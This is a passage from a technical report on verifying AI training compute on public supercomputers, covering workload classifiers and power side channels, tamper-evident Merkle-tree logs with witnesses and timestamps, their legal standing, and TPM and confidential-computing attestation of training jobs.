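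Nearly half of the training runs were disguised. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. The classifier reliably detected disguises it had been trained on. On new ones, its accuracy averaged 95.2%, excluding disguises that exploited knowledge of how an earlier version worked. Detection of those dropped to between 43% and 87%. An operator should probably keep the details of its classifier private, and should expect accuracy to fall below the headline figure if anyone seriously tries to evade it.

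Large runs seem harder to hide. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of each type of disguised multi-GPU training, because GPUs that train together have to exchange data in recognisable patterns. This is encouraging for detecting a 512-GPU run, although the tests used at most eight GPUs.

A verifier who doesn't trust the operator's readings could measure the hardware's electricity use independently. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took 930 five-second recordings at 10 million samples per second. The recordings covered 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier sorted them into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models absent from its training data. The optimizer's update was especially easy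 to recognise because the chip mostly moves data during that step and draws less power.

Disguise lowered these results too. Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected three of the four at least 99% of the time and the hardest 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the optimizer's update raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%, but they wrote that rule knowing the disguise, and a real evader could adapt to it. The disguises also made training 28–69% slower, so the same training would use more of a user's allocation on a public cluster.

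Both experiments required the researchers to guess how people might hide training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoided this by using a detector fitted only to the declared work, which flags anything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 during idle time, inference, ordinary training and five types of disguised training. The detector was fitted only to the idle and inference recordings. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training.

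He also ran the detector continuously for a day. To limit false alarms, he had it raise an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows looked wrong. It caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. These are the best results of the three experiments, but they come from one GPU and one model of 168 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of the model in the running example.

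The weakness of this method is the reference recording. If the verifier leaves out some of the declared work, the failure is usually obvious. Without idle time in the reference, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. A corrupted reference is much worse, because the day-to-day results would not reveal it. If the operator manages to run some training while the verifier records the supposedly normal work, the detector can come to treat training as normal and raise no alarm when it happens later. Kimpson suggests occasionally running a known training job to see whether the detector flags it, but he found that a corrupted detector can pass this check and still miss hidden training.

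Storing fine-grained power recordings for years could also expose users' trade secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used similar signals to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks. Nine readings a second reveal much less, and are probably enough when nobody suspects the project's operator.

### How much a power meter can rule out

It would be convenient if a trusted power meter could also show how much computation took place, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how tightly it can do this against an operator who is trying to hide something. They split the energy $E$ that the meter records into three parts:

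$$E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E_0$$

Here $C_d$ is the number of declared operations, $C_h$ is the number of hidden ones, $r_d$ and $r_h$ are the energy used per declared and hidden operation, and $E_0$ is the energy used by everything else, such as cooling and idle power. The verifier knows $E$ and has been told $C_d$, but the energy per operation isn't constant. It depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. The same amount of energy could therefore run a few operations that each use a lot or many that each use little.

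If the declared work could plausibly have cost anything between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ per operation, the verifier has to accept any total up to the expensive end. An operator who in fact worked at the cheap end can spend the difference on hidden work:

$$C_h \le \frac{(r_{\max} - r_{\min})\, C_d + \Delta E_0}{r_h^{\min}}$$

where $\Delta E_0$ is the uncertainty about the overhead and $r_h^{\min}$ is the lowest possible cost of a hidden operation. The more honest work there is, the more room there is to hide something behind it. (Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, which sets a second limit.)

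Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on A100s and expressed the possible hidden work as a fraction of the machine's full-speed capacity in the declared number format. In the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work of 1.16 times that capacity. The fraction can exceed one because other formats run faster. The worst case assumes that every unknown favours the cheater at once, which real hardware may not allow, but they also found a way to hide work equal to at least 0.41 of that capacity. With the strongest extra checks they considered, such as re-running the declared work under observed conditions, the figure fell to 0.059.

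As a rough illustration, suppose the same fractions held for the example's 33,700 H100-hours. Then 0.41 of capacity is about $4.9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, so a second run as big as the declared one could go undetected. A fraction of 1.16 exceeds capacity, so the meter would not lower the ceiling that the scheduler's log already gives. At 0.059, the hidden work could be at most about 15% of the declared run, which is a useful limit. But getting that limit requires re-running the declared work, and a verifier who can do that has better evidence than a power meter provides.

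### How many flags are right

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that users declare 10,000 jobs as something other than training, and that 200 of them are in fact training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a recall of 98.9%, meaning that it flagged 98.9% of real training, and a false-positive rate of 3.06%, meaning that it wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. The share of flags that are right is then

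$$\frac{0.989 \times 200}{0.989 \times 200 + 0.0306 \times 9{,}800} \approx \frac{198}{198 + 300} \approx 40\%.$$

Of the roughly 500 flagged jobs, 300 would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. If only 20 of the 10,000 jobs were training, about 6% of the flags would be correct. Suspending accounts based on a flag alone would be a bad policy.

The calculation also makes the classifier look better than it is, because Rahman and Tajdari measured those rates on 30-second windows, not whole jobs. A one-hour job has 120 windows. If the operator flagged a job whenever any window looked like training, and errors were independent across windows, about 98% of honest one-hour jobs would be flagged. Errors within a job are probably correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but the operator still needs a stricter rule. Kimpson's requirement of three windows out of five is one option, but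 the operator should measure the error rate per job on its own cluster before relying on any rule.

Other layers of the job record can clear many of the false alarms with little effort. Suppose the process records show that 270 of the 300 flagged honest jobs were running well-known simulation software, and that none of the 198 real training jobs could be mistaken for such software. Then 228 flags remain, and 87% of them are correct. The operator can ask those users what they were doing, and most of the honest ones should be able to explain briefly.

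### Comparing the job with the project

Training is allowed on most of these clusters, though, and is often the reason the state bought the GPUs. Detecting training isn't useful when a project applied for time to train a language model. A funding agency needs to know whether the jobs match what the developer said the project would do.

Jakobsche and Ciorba frame their classifier in much the same way. They ask whether a program resembles what the user or their group normally runs, whether it resembles what people normally run for that allocation's purpose, and whether it resembles anything that shouldn't be on the cluster. A sudden change in a user's programs might mean the project has drifted from its purpose or somebody has stolen the login.

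For example, a project might win time for climate simulations but run jobs that load PyTorch instead of climate libraries, hold 512 GPUs for three days and show the regular power pattern of training. That is a good reason to ask questions, though not proof of wrongdoing, since climate scientists also train neural networks. Mismatches can be subtler in a project that did declare training. If the developer proposed to adapt an existing small model, which might take a few hundred GPU-hours, and the log shows 33,700, the verifier can tell without a classifier that something has changed.

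This comparison works only if the application was specific, because a description like "AI research" matches practically any job. UKRI already asks applicants for the number of GPU-hours, and it could also ask for the rough size of the model, the number of tokens, the number format and the main software. The operator could then calculate the expected compute beforehand and compare it with the log after each job.

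Even a perfect match doesn't show what data the model was trained on. GPUs do nearly the same arithmetic on any text, so the 8-billion-parameter model would take the same number of hours and draw about the same power whether its trillion tokens came from medical journals or pirated novels. The counters also can't distinguish one set of final weights from another.

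## Protecting the log against later alteration

Slurm normally keeps its accounting records in an ordinary database. An administrator with the password can change or delete a row, and someone who reads the database a year later will probably not notice. An operator can make such changes detectable by using a modest amount of cryptography, most of it decades old, and getting a few outsiders to store short strings of characters. The cryptography achieves very little without the outsiders.

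### Chaining the records together

The simplest method is a *hash chain*. The operator puts the records in order, $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, and stores next to each one a hash of that record joined to the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, x_i)$$

The newest hash, called the head, depends on every record in the log. If an administrator edits record 4,000,000 in a log of ten million, that record's hash changes, and so do the six million hashes after it.

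However, the administrator can recompute those six million hashes in a few seconds on an ordinary computer and produce a valid chain. The edit is detectable only if someone outside the operator's control has kept an earlier head that the new chain doesn't reproduce. So the operator has to send heads out regularly, and anything logged since the last one can still be changed unnoticed. One easy way to send them out is to print the current head at the end of every job's output, which would leave copies with hundreds of users.

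### Keys that the machine forgets

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, dealt with a machine that can't always reach a safe server and that an attacker might one day take over. The machine and a trusted server share a secret key $A_0$ at the start. For entry number $j$, the machine then does the following (slightly simplified):

1. It derives an encryption key from $A_j$ and encrypts the entry.
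2. It extends the hash chain over the encrypted entry, which gives a new head $Y_j$.
3. It computes $Z_j = \mathrm{MAC}(A_j, Y_j)$, a short tag that nobody can produce without the key $A_j$.
4. It replaces the key with $A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$ and erases $A_j$.

A hash can't be reversed, so an intruder who breaks in after entry $t$ finds $A_{t+1}$ but can't recover $A_t$ or any earlier key, and therefore can't forge a tag for an old entry. They can delete old entries, but the server holds $A_0$ and can compute the correct tag for each position, so it will detect the gap. They also can't cut off the end of the log and continue from there, because the next entry would need a key that no longer exists.

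Schneier and Kelsey say that cryptography cannot stop an intruder from deleting log entries. Preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disk or paper. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Nothing can protect entries written after the break-in, since the intruder then controls what the machine logs.

The scheme works against an outside intruder or an administrator who turns dishonest later, but not against an operator who is dishonest from the first day, because that operator can keep a copy of $A_0$ and rewrite everything. Anyone who holds $A_0$ to check the log can also forge it, which creates a problem specific to public clusters. If the funder holds the key and accuses a company of misusing its allocation, the company has little reason to accept the log as evidence.

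A machine with a reliable connection to a trusted server can send it each log entry immediately, and Schneier and Kelsey say their method of changing keys is only interesting when there is no such connection. A public cluster is nearly always online and its job records are small, so changing keys is mostly a secondary protection, useful during outages or for hardware readings that nodes store and send in batches.

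### Trees instead of chains

Checking a record against a hash chain also requires a lot of data. To prove that one record belongs to a chain of ten million, the operator has to supply a hash for every later record, which averages five million hashes, or 160 megabytes. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) compared hash chains with their tree-based prototype on a log of 80 million events. A proof from a hash chain could take 800 megabytes, while the prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

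The structure they built on is the *Merkle tree*. The operator hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, the root. With seven records, the tree looks like this:

```
                R7
             /      \
        h1234        h567
        /   \        /   \
     h12    h34    h56    h7
     / \    / \    / \
   h1  h2 h3  h4 h5  h6
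```

Here h4 is the hash of record 4, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 joined together, and R7 is the root for all seven records.

The largest working example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies how to build the hash tree. A record's hash is $H(\texttt{0x00} \,\|\, x)$ and a parent's hash is $H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, \text{left} \,\|\, \text{right})$. The different first bytes stop anyone from passing off a pair of joined hashes as a record. If the number of records isn't a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than the total, here four.

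An *inclusion proof* shows that a record is in the tree. To prove that record 4 is there, the operator supplies the record and three hashes (h3, h12 and h567). The verifier hashes the record to get h4, combines it with h3 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h567. If the result equals R7, the record is in the log, because finding a different record that leads to the same root would require breaking the hash function.

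A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the verifier saved the root when the log had three records, $R_3 = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{12} \,\|\, h_3)$. The operator supplies h3, h4, h12 and h567. The verifier checks that h12 and h3 give the saved $R_3$, then uses all four hashes to rebuild R7. An operator who had altered record 2 in the meantime could not supply hashes that produce both roots.

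Proofs grow very slowly because each extra level doubles the number of records. For ten million job records,

$$\lceil \log_2 10{,}000{,}000 \rceil = 24 \text{ hashes}, \qquad 24 \times 32 = 768 \text{ bytes}.$$

That is the exact size for the first 8.4 million records, which sit in the full left branch. Proofs for later records are slightly smaller. A consistency proof takes at most one more hash, or 800 bytes in total. A developer could store the proofs for all three jobs in the example run in a file smaller than a photo thumbnail.

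Speed isn't an obstacle either. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core while signing every event, so it could log ten million job records in about 95 minutes. There are many more process records than job records, but the 2.3 million that SIREN collected on LUMI would take only about 22 minutes.

The proofs only help if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that a dishonest logger can tamper with an entry without being detected if it knows that nobody will check that entry. Developers have a reason to check that their own jobs are present and that nobody has charged other jobs to their accounts, but not to report a missing job that they want kept out of the log. The funder or an auditor therefore needs to check the log as a whole.

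### Different logs for different readers

A dishonest operator can get around all of this by keeping two logs, one with the embarrassing job and one without, and showing the first to the developer and the second to the funder. Each log is a valid tree with valid proofs, and each reader sees their log grow consistently from month to month. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues note in *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) that this *split-view attack* is always possible when readers deal only with the server. Laurie and colleagues concede the same about Certificate Transparency and conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

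*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) explains that someone who steals an honest operator's signing key can use it to show false logs to chosen victims. The operator may not know about the attack.

The remedy is to have outsiders, called *witnesses*, co-sign the root. At regular intervals the operator publishes a *log checkpoint*, a signed note of the log's name, size and root. (This is unrelated to a checkpoint of a model's weights.) Each witness remembers the last log checkpoint it signed. According to Transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network*, a witness signs a new one only after verifying a consistency proof from those it signed before. The reader accepts a log checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it.

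Suppose a log has $N$ witnesses and readers require $q$ signatures on each checkpoint. Two conflicting checkpoints with $q$ signatures each must have at least $2q - N$ signers in common. An honest witness never signs both, so the operator needs at least $2q - N$ dishonest witnesses to split the log. With seven witnesses and five required signatures, the operator would need at least three dishonest witnesses, and two witnesses could be offline at any time without delaying checkpoints. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust"* describes the same arithmetic at a larger scale, where over 3,000 participants could withstand 1,000 colluding ones, but a supercomputer doesn't need that many witnesses.

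Witnessing takes little work because a witness needs only the proof and a few lines of text, however big the log is. The sample in *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, covers a log of 20.9 million entries. In the version by Meiklejohn and colleagues, witnesses don't have to communicate with one another, and each reader decides which signatures to require. They also suggest that independent log operators could act as witnesses for each other. The organisations that run EuroHPC's machines could do this now. So could Bristol and Cambridge, though they would not be very convincing as independent witnesses because they have the same funder. A foreign government that checks a state's cluster would want its own witness.

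Readers of the log need to trust overlapping sets of witnesses. If the funder trusts only one group and the developer only another, an operator can show each group a different log. An operator can also hide recent entries by serving an old, fully signed checkpoint. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes preventing this by checking the time in the witnesses' signatures. Adding a transparency log to his small public directory of encryption keys took fewer than 500 lines of code with existing open-source tools, so the software should not be the expensive part.

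Witnessed logs also help against an operator and a developer who agree to lie after a job has run. If both were honest when it ran, outsiders have already signed a root that covers its record, so the two can't remove the record later and would have to conspire before the operator logs the job.

### Fixing the time

A signature doesn't show when it was made, since the signer can set the clock to any date. A *trusted timestamp* takes the time from an outside party instead. Under the Time-Stamp Protocol (RFC 3161), a 2001 internet standard, the operator sends a timestamping authority a hash of the data, but not the data itself. The authority adds the current time and a serial number, signs the result and sends it back.

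One timestamp on the log's root covers every record beneath it. If the operator gets a timestamp each hour, then in 2030 nobody at the cluster can backdate a false job record to 2026, because no root timestamped in 2026 would cover it. The forgery would require the timestamping authority's help or its stolen key.

A timestamp shows only that a record existed by a certain time. If the timestamp is three o'clock on Friday, the operator may have written the record days earlier. The hourly roots narrow down when a record entered the log. If it is missing from the two o'clock root but present in the three o'clock one, it must have entered between them. A verifier can compare that hour with the job's stated end time. An innocent outage might explain a long delay, but the delay also gave the operator time to edit the record.

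Timestamps can also become unreliable over time, because the authority's certificate expires and a hash function that is safe today may be weak in fifteen years. The operator should have the old timestamps and roots stamped again before either happens. This takes a few minutes a year but is easy to forget.

### SCITT, a standard for such logs

An operator can use an existing format for this. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). Its architecture, described in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, generalises Certificate Transparency to signed statements about any product. The document gives only software examples, but the design isn't specific to software.

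When a job ends on a cluster, the operator could sign a statement about it and send it to a *transparency service*, preferably one that somebody else runs. The service would check the signature, apply its published *registration policy* (for example, that every job record must include a project number and a job number), add the statement to its log and return a *receipt*. The receipt is a signed inclusion proof, which a verifier can check years later without contacting the service. The developer could register commitments from the training run under the same identifier, so that a verifier finds everything about one run together.

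Several features of the log suit a public cluster. The registration policy must itself be in the log, so the service can't quietly change what it accepts. If the payload is too big or too sensitive to send, the issuer can sign and register its hash instead. If an entry turns out to be wrong, the issuer registers a corrected statement, and both remain visible.

One provision lets a service whose signing key has been stolen roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. This is sensible, but a dishonest service could also use a rollback to remove an entry. The offer letter should require the service to tell the witnesses about any rollback and keep the abandoned part of the log.

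The architecture became RFC 9943 in June 2026. It is a Proposed Standard, the first formal level of internet standard. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page from late November shows the rest still in progress. The specification for the service's programming interface is with the editors who prepare documents for publication, and a receipt format for one kind of ledger goes before the IETF's steering group on 17 December. The page also lists 39 related documents. Most are proposals from individuals, and a large share of these cover logging the actions of AI agents. None of the titles mentions model training. A cluster operator can adopt the architecture now but would have to write its own rules for job records.

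### False entries and missing ones

If an operator logs a job as having used 256 GPUs when it used 512, the tree, the witnesses and the timestamps will preserve the false number. Birkholz and colleagues write that registration only proves that the issuer produced the statement. But registration also commits the operator to one version, which a verifier can compare with other evidence.

Omitted events are harder to detect than altered ones, but sequence numbers help. If the cluster numbers jobs consecutively at submission, a log with jobs 811,201 and 811,203 but no 811,202 is clearly missing an entry. The cluster should log each submission immediately, before anyone knows whether the job will be embarrassing, and log the end of the job as a separate entry. It should also give the developer a signed receipt with the job's number. Certificate Transparency uses the same idea. Anyone with a signed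 promise that an entry is in the log can demand proof, and failure to produce it is evidence against the log.

An administrator can still start a program directly on the nodes without going through the scheduler, and then it has no number. To find such a program, the verifier has to compare the log with records that other systems or other people keep. For any period, the GPU-hours should balance:

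$$\text{logged jobs} + \text{idle} + \text{maintenance} = \text{number of GPUs} \times \text{hours}$$

Suppose somebody hides the example run on a machine with Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs. The run's 33,700 GPU-hours are less than 0.9% of the machine's total of about 3.9 million over a 30-day month, so the gap could easily be mistaken for rounding or repairs. During the 66 hours of the run, however, its 512 GPUs are 9.4% of the machine. The verifier should therefore reconcile by the hour and by the node rather than by monthly total.

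Node-uptime records show whether each server was on and which were under repair. If an operator logs 64 nodes as broken for three days while they run normally, the uptime records contradict the log. The operator usually keeps these records too, so they are more useful against one dishonest administrator than against the whole organisation.

Billing records come from further away. When the scheduler charges a job to an allocation, the project's balance falls, and the developer and the funder can both see the balance. An insider who deletes the job has to restore the hours or leave a discrepancy. (If the developer is in on it, they will not report the extra hours.)

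Electricity readings are better still, because the supplier measures them. At 700 watts each, 512 H100s draw about 360 kilowatts, which is easy to notice if they are logged as idle. It is much harder to notice if the operator attributes the power to declared jobs on the same nodes, and the earlier calculation showed how much undeclared work an operator can hide this way. Reconciliation will catch a large job that somebody left out of the log, but probably not a small one or one that a patient operator has blended into the rest.

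### Who keeps what

A log open to everyone would show competitors which company is training, on how many GPUs and for how long, so it is sensible to keep the readable records separate from the hashes.

| Party | Keeps in readable form | Keeps only as hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Job records and hardware readings | The developer's commitments |
| Developer | Code, data, checkpoints and copies of its own job records | Roots and proofs |
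| Funder | The application and its conditions | Roots, until it asks to see a record |
| Transparency service | Its registration policy | One commitment per record |
| Witnesses and timestamping authority | Nothing | Roots |

A plain hash isn't enough to hide a job record, because someone can hash every possible record and look for a match. If a record held only a project name and a start time, 500 projects and the 2.6 million seconds in a month would give 1.3 billion possibilities, which one GPU could hash within seconds. Valsorda faced the same problem with email addresses and solved it with a keyed function that only the server can compute. For job records, adding a long random number to each one before hashing is enough, as in the commitments described earlier.

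The operator might lose that random number. Without it, nobody can open the commitment, and a verifier can't tell whether the operator lost it by accident or is refusing to reveal an incriminating record. Valsorda makes the same point about his own service and insists on saving the original data before its hash enters the log. The operator and the developer should each keep a copy of the random number, preferably in different backup systems.

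Losing a signing key is less serious than having it stolen. If the key is lost, old signatures still verify with the public key, and the operator can introduce a new key through the log. A thief can sign new statements, but can't add them to the entries covered by a root that witnesses have already signed.

A verifier may need to see some fields but should not see others. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, every entry has its own encryption key, and the trusted server gives a verifier keys only for the types of entry they may read. An auditor could therefore read the scheduler's entries without seeing which programs ran. The hashes still reveal how many entries are added each day, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that combining a log with neighbouring databases could expose the order in which somebody built things. Adding entries from all projects in hourly batches hides most of this information.

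The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets protects information only if its holder took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act has a similar condition. A company that lets an operator publish its training settings could therefore lose trade-secret protection for them. Publishing a properly randomised commitment to the settings should not have that effect, since it reveals nothing about them.

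Keeping the log takes far less storage than keeping everything it refers to. Ten million job records of a kilobyte each take 10 gigabytes, and the hashes for the whole tree take another 640 megabytes. The example run's checkpoints alone take 28 terabytes. If the developer deletes them after a year, the log still holds their hashes, but there is nothing left to compare the hashes with. UKRI may ask Bristol about outputs for seven years after its grant ends, and the EU AI Act makes a foreign model provider's EU representative keep technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Either period would be defensible for the log, but a funder might accept keeping only a sample of the checkpoints.

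An append-only log can't erase entries, which can conflict with data protection law when they contain personal data such as login names. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, organisations must not keep personal data longer than necessary, and Article 17 lets people demand erasure in some cases, with exceptions that include legal claims. If the log contains only commitments, the operator can delete the readable record and its random number, leaving a string that nobody can connect to anyone. The operator should avoid deriving all the random numbers from one master key, even though this is convenient for backups, because the operator could then recompute a number it had promised to delete.

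Another method for readable logs is Crosby and Wallach's tree, which can label records with attributes such as an expiry date. The operator can then delete expired records and prove that it deleted nothing else. A funder could agree in advance that the operator will delete names after, say, three years and job sizes after ten.

### Standing in court

Since December 2017, two provisions of the Federal Rules of Evidence have let parties in American federal courts authenticate electronic records with a written certificate from a qualified person, normally without bringing that person to court. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system, and the certificate must show that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if a process of digital identification shows that the copy matches the original. The committee that drafted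 the rule gives matching hash values as the usual example. Under both provisions, the other side must get advance notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

Certification settles only that a record is authentic, meaning it is what the party claims. The opponent can still argue that the record is irrelevant, misleading or wrong. Fields that a person typed in, such as the project's description, may also count as hearsay and need an exception. The usual one is Rule 803(6), which covers records that an organisation makes regularly and at the time of the events, but it doesn't apply if the opponent shows that the circumstances make the record untrustworthy. Neither 902(13) nor 803(6) requires a Merkle tree, but with one, a system administrator who signed the certificate and is asked whether they could have changed the record afterwards can offer evidence beyond their own word.

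Under Article 41 of the EU's eIDAS Regulation (No 910/2014), a court may not reject a timestamp merely because it is electronic or is not qualified. A qualified timestamp, which comes from a provider that national authorities supervise, also carries a legal presumption that its date and time are accurate and that nobody has changed the data since, so anyone who disputes this has to prove otherwise. Article 42 sets the technical conditions for qualified timestamps, including an accurate time source linked to Coordinated Universal Time.

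Regulation 2024/1183 added electronic ledgers to the EU's eIDAS Regulation in 2024. Article 45k gives the records in a qualified ledger a presumption of integrity and of correct, unique chronological order. Under Article 45l, one or more qualified providers must create and manage the ledger, establish where the records came from, and make any later change immediately detectable. A cluster's own log wouldn't qualify, however good its cryptography, unless the operator became a qualified provider or hired one. A court could still admit an unqualified log as evidence, but without the presumption.

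For most European operators, the cheap option is to run an ordinary log and buy a qualified timestamp for its root every hour. The presumption then covers the root, and an inclusion proof links a particular job record to it. A judge may need an expert to explain the 24 hashes in that proof. Britain kept the 2014 timestamp rules when it left the EU, but the ledger rules came later and don't apply there, so a log at Bristol could use only the timestamp presumption. None of these presumptions covers whether the record was true when the operator wrote it.

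## Attesting the machines and software that ran the job

Job records come from software on the cluster's nodes, and an administrator could alter that software before anything reaches the log. *Attestation* helps because a chip signs a statement of what the machine loaded, using a key the administrator can't extract. On a public cluster, attestation is mostly a check on the operator, because the developer normally can't change the system software.

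### From a key in a chip to a signed report

Most server motherboards carry a *trusted platform module* (TPM), a small security chip. Its manufacturer gives it a private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key, so that others can tell a real TPM from an imitation. (The TPM signs its reports with a second key, which it can prove belongs to the same chip.)

The TPM also contains registers that ordinary software can't set to a value of its choice. Software can only *extend* a register $R$, which replaces its value with a hash of the old value and a new entry:

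$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{component}))$$

*Measured boot* uses the same hash chain that protects a log to record what a server loads as it starts. The first piece of firmware hashes the next piece, extends a register with the result, and only then starts it. That piece does the same for the bootloader, which loads the operating system. The bootloader does the same for the core of the operating system, which can then measure drivers and other programs. Malicious software loaded in this sequence is therefore recorded in the register before it can run, and it can't erase the record because these registers reset only when the machine restarts. Nothing measures the first piece of firmware, so the verifier has to assume that it is sound.

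Measured boot doesn't block anything. A related feature called secure boot prevents software from starting if it lacks an approved signature, and a server can use both.

To get a report, the verifier sends the node a random number $n$, and the TPM signs it together with the register values:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_{\text{TPM}},\; n \,\|\, R_0 \,\|\, R_1 \,\|\, \ldots)$$

Without the random number, a dishonest operator could save a good report on Monday, load altered software on Tuesday, and keep sending Monday's report.

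Newer data-centre GPUs have their own form of attestation. Nvidia fuses keys onto the H100 when it makes the chip, as Ansari explains, and the GPU checks the signature on its firmware when it starts. It can then produce a signed report about itself, which protected software on the CPU verifies.

### Who checks the report

The IETF's 2023 architecture for remote attestation, RFC 9334, divides the work into roles. The node is the *attester*, which produces the evidence. The *endorser*, usually the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the signing key. The *reference value provider* publishes the hashes that approved software should produce. The *verifier* checks the evidence against the endorsement and the published hashes, then passes its conclusion to the *relying party*, which decides how to act on it. A funding agency that does its own checking would be both verifier and relying party.

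If the operator supplies both a node's software and the reference values (the list of expected hashes), altered software will pass attestation because its hash will be on the list. An independent auditor therefore has to inspect the software and publish its hash, preferably in the transparency log. Nodes on a cluster usually start from one shared system image, so a single inspection can cover hundreds of them. But operators install security updates often, and each one changes the hash, so the auditor needs a quick way to approve new versions.

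### Following one job

Suppose the operator wants to attest the first of the three jobs that train the 8-billion-parameter model. It could do so as follows:

1. The scheduler assigns 64 nodes. A checking service sends each node a fresh random number, and each returns signed reports from its TPM and its eight GPUs. The scheduler replaces any node with an unknown hash.
2. A launcher, which is part of the measured system image, hashes the developer's container on each node and extends a TPM register with the result. Only then does it start the container. It also hashes the training script and settings files if they are outside the container.
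3. The developer supplies a hash of the dataset, and the launcher checks the files against it. At 4 bytes per token, the trillion tokens take up 4 terabytes. Each node hashes about 63 gigabytes, which takes roughly a minute at 1 gigabyte per second.
4. When the job ends, the launcher hashes the last checkpoint. It signs a statement containing the job number and the hashes of the container, settings, data, starting checkpoint and final checkpoint.

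A TPM can restrict a key so that it works only while the registers hold particular values. The operator can sign the final statement with such a key, which an altered launcher can't use. The statement then goes into the log alongside the job record.

The starting hash in the second job's statement should match the final hash in the first job's. If it doesn't, the second job resumed from a different file, perhaps an earlier checkpoint after a crash or a model trained somewhere else.

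Files on shared storage can change after the launcher hashes them but before the training program reads them. The launcher can detect such changes by checking each piece of the dataset against a Merkle tree, built beforehand, as the program reads it. The container also shouldn't have internet access during the run, because it could download code or data that the hashes don't cover.

The signed statement shows that the approved launcher gave a particular program access to particular data, and that the program output a particular checkpoint. It doesn't show that the program learned anything from the data, since somebody could have hidden a finished model in the container. An auditor who has the container can open it and look for a hidden model.

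### AICert, an early attempt

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, and Mithril Security, a start-up, built a small version of this in 2024. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes the system, AICert, which produces a *bill of materials* for a model, a list of the code, data and computing power that went into it. An auditor can often check such a list for ordinary software by rebuilding the program. Aguirre and Millet argue that this doesn't work for AI models, because repeating the training costs too much and usually gives different weights, so a trusted system has to certify each step as it happens.

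AICert used a TPM to measure the firmware, bootloader and critical system files. It then produced a certificate, which others could check, binding the training procedure and data to the hash of the resulting weights. The code is open source. AICert worked only for *fine-tuning* (further training of an existing model), and only with public data on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The TPM was a virtual one provided by Azure, so a verifier had to trust Microsoft's software as well as a chip. No third party had audited the system.

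A hash identifies a dataset, but somebody still has to read the dataset to find out whether it contains copyrighted books or examples designed to create a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). Aguirre and Millet therefore go too far when they write that a verifier could use AICert to confirm that fine-tuning used no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoors. Their own list of unfinished work includes detecting poisoned data.

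### Protecting a job while it runs

Measured boot records what a server loaded, but an administrator with full privileges can still read or change a job's memory afterwards. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a processor hardware feature that prevents this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes TDX, Intel's version for its CPUs. The CPU encrypts the memory of an entire virtual machine with keys that the server's operating system never holds, detects tampering with that memory, and signs a report of what the virtual machine contained at launch.

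AMD's equivalent of Intel's TDX is SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects a single process rather than a whole virtual machine. Ansari considers TDX more relevant for checking AI training because it could hold a complete training job. Ansari treats SGX as a warning because researchers repeatedly found weaknesses in it.

Nvidia's *confidential computing* mode extends the protection to GPUs. The GPU starts in a protected state, and the system encrypts data passing between the CPU and GPU. In servers with several GPUs, it also encrypts traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between them. The GPU releases the session keys only after the attestation checks succeed.

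| Measured item | When | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| The node's firmware, bootloader and operating system | As the server starts | The TPM |
| The protected virtual machine | As it launches | The CPU, with a key certified by Intel or AMD |
| The GPU's firmware and configuration | As the GPU starts | The GPU, with a key certified by Nvidia |
| Container, settings and data | As the job starts | The launcher |
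| Final checkpoint | As the job ends | The launcher |

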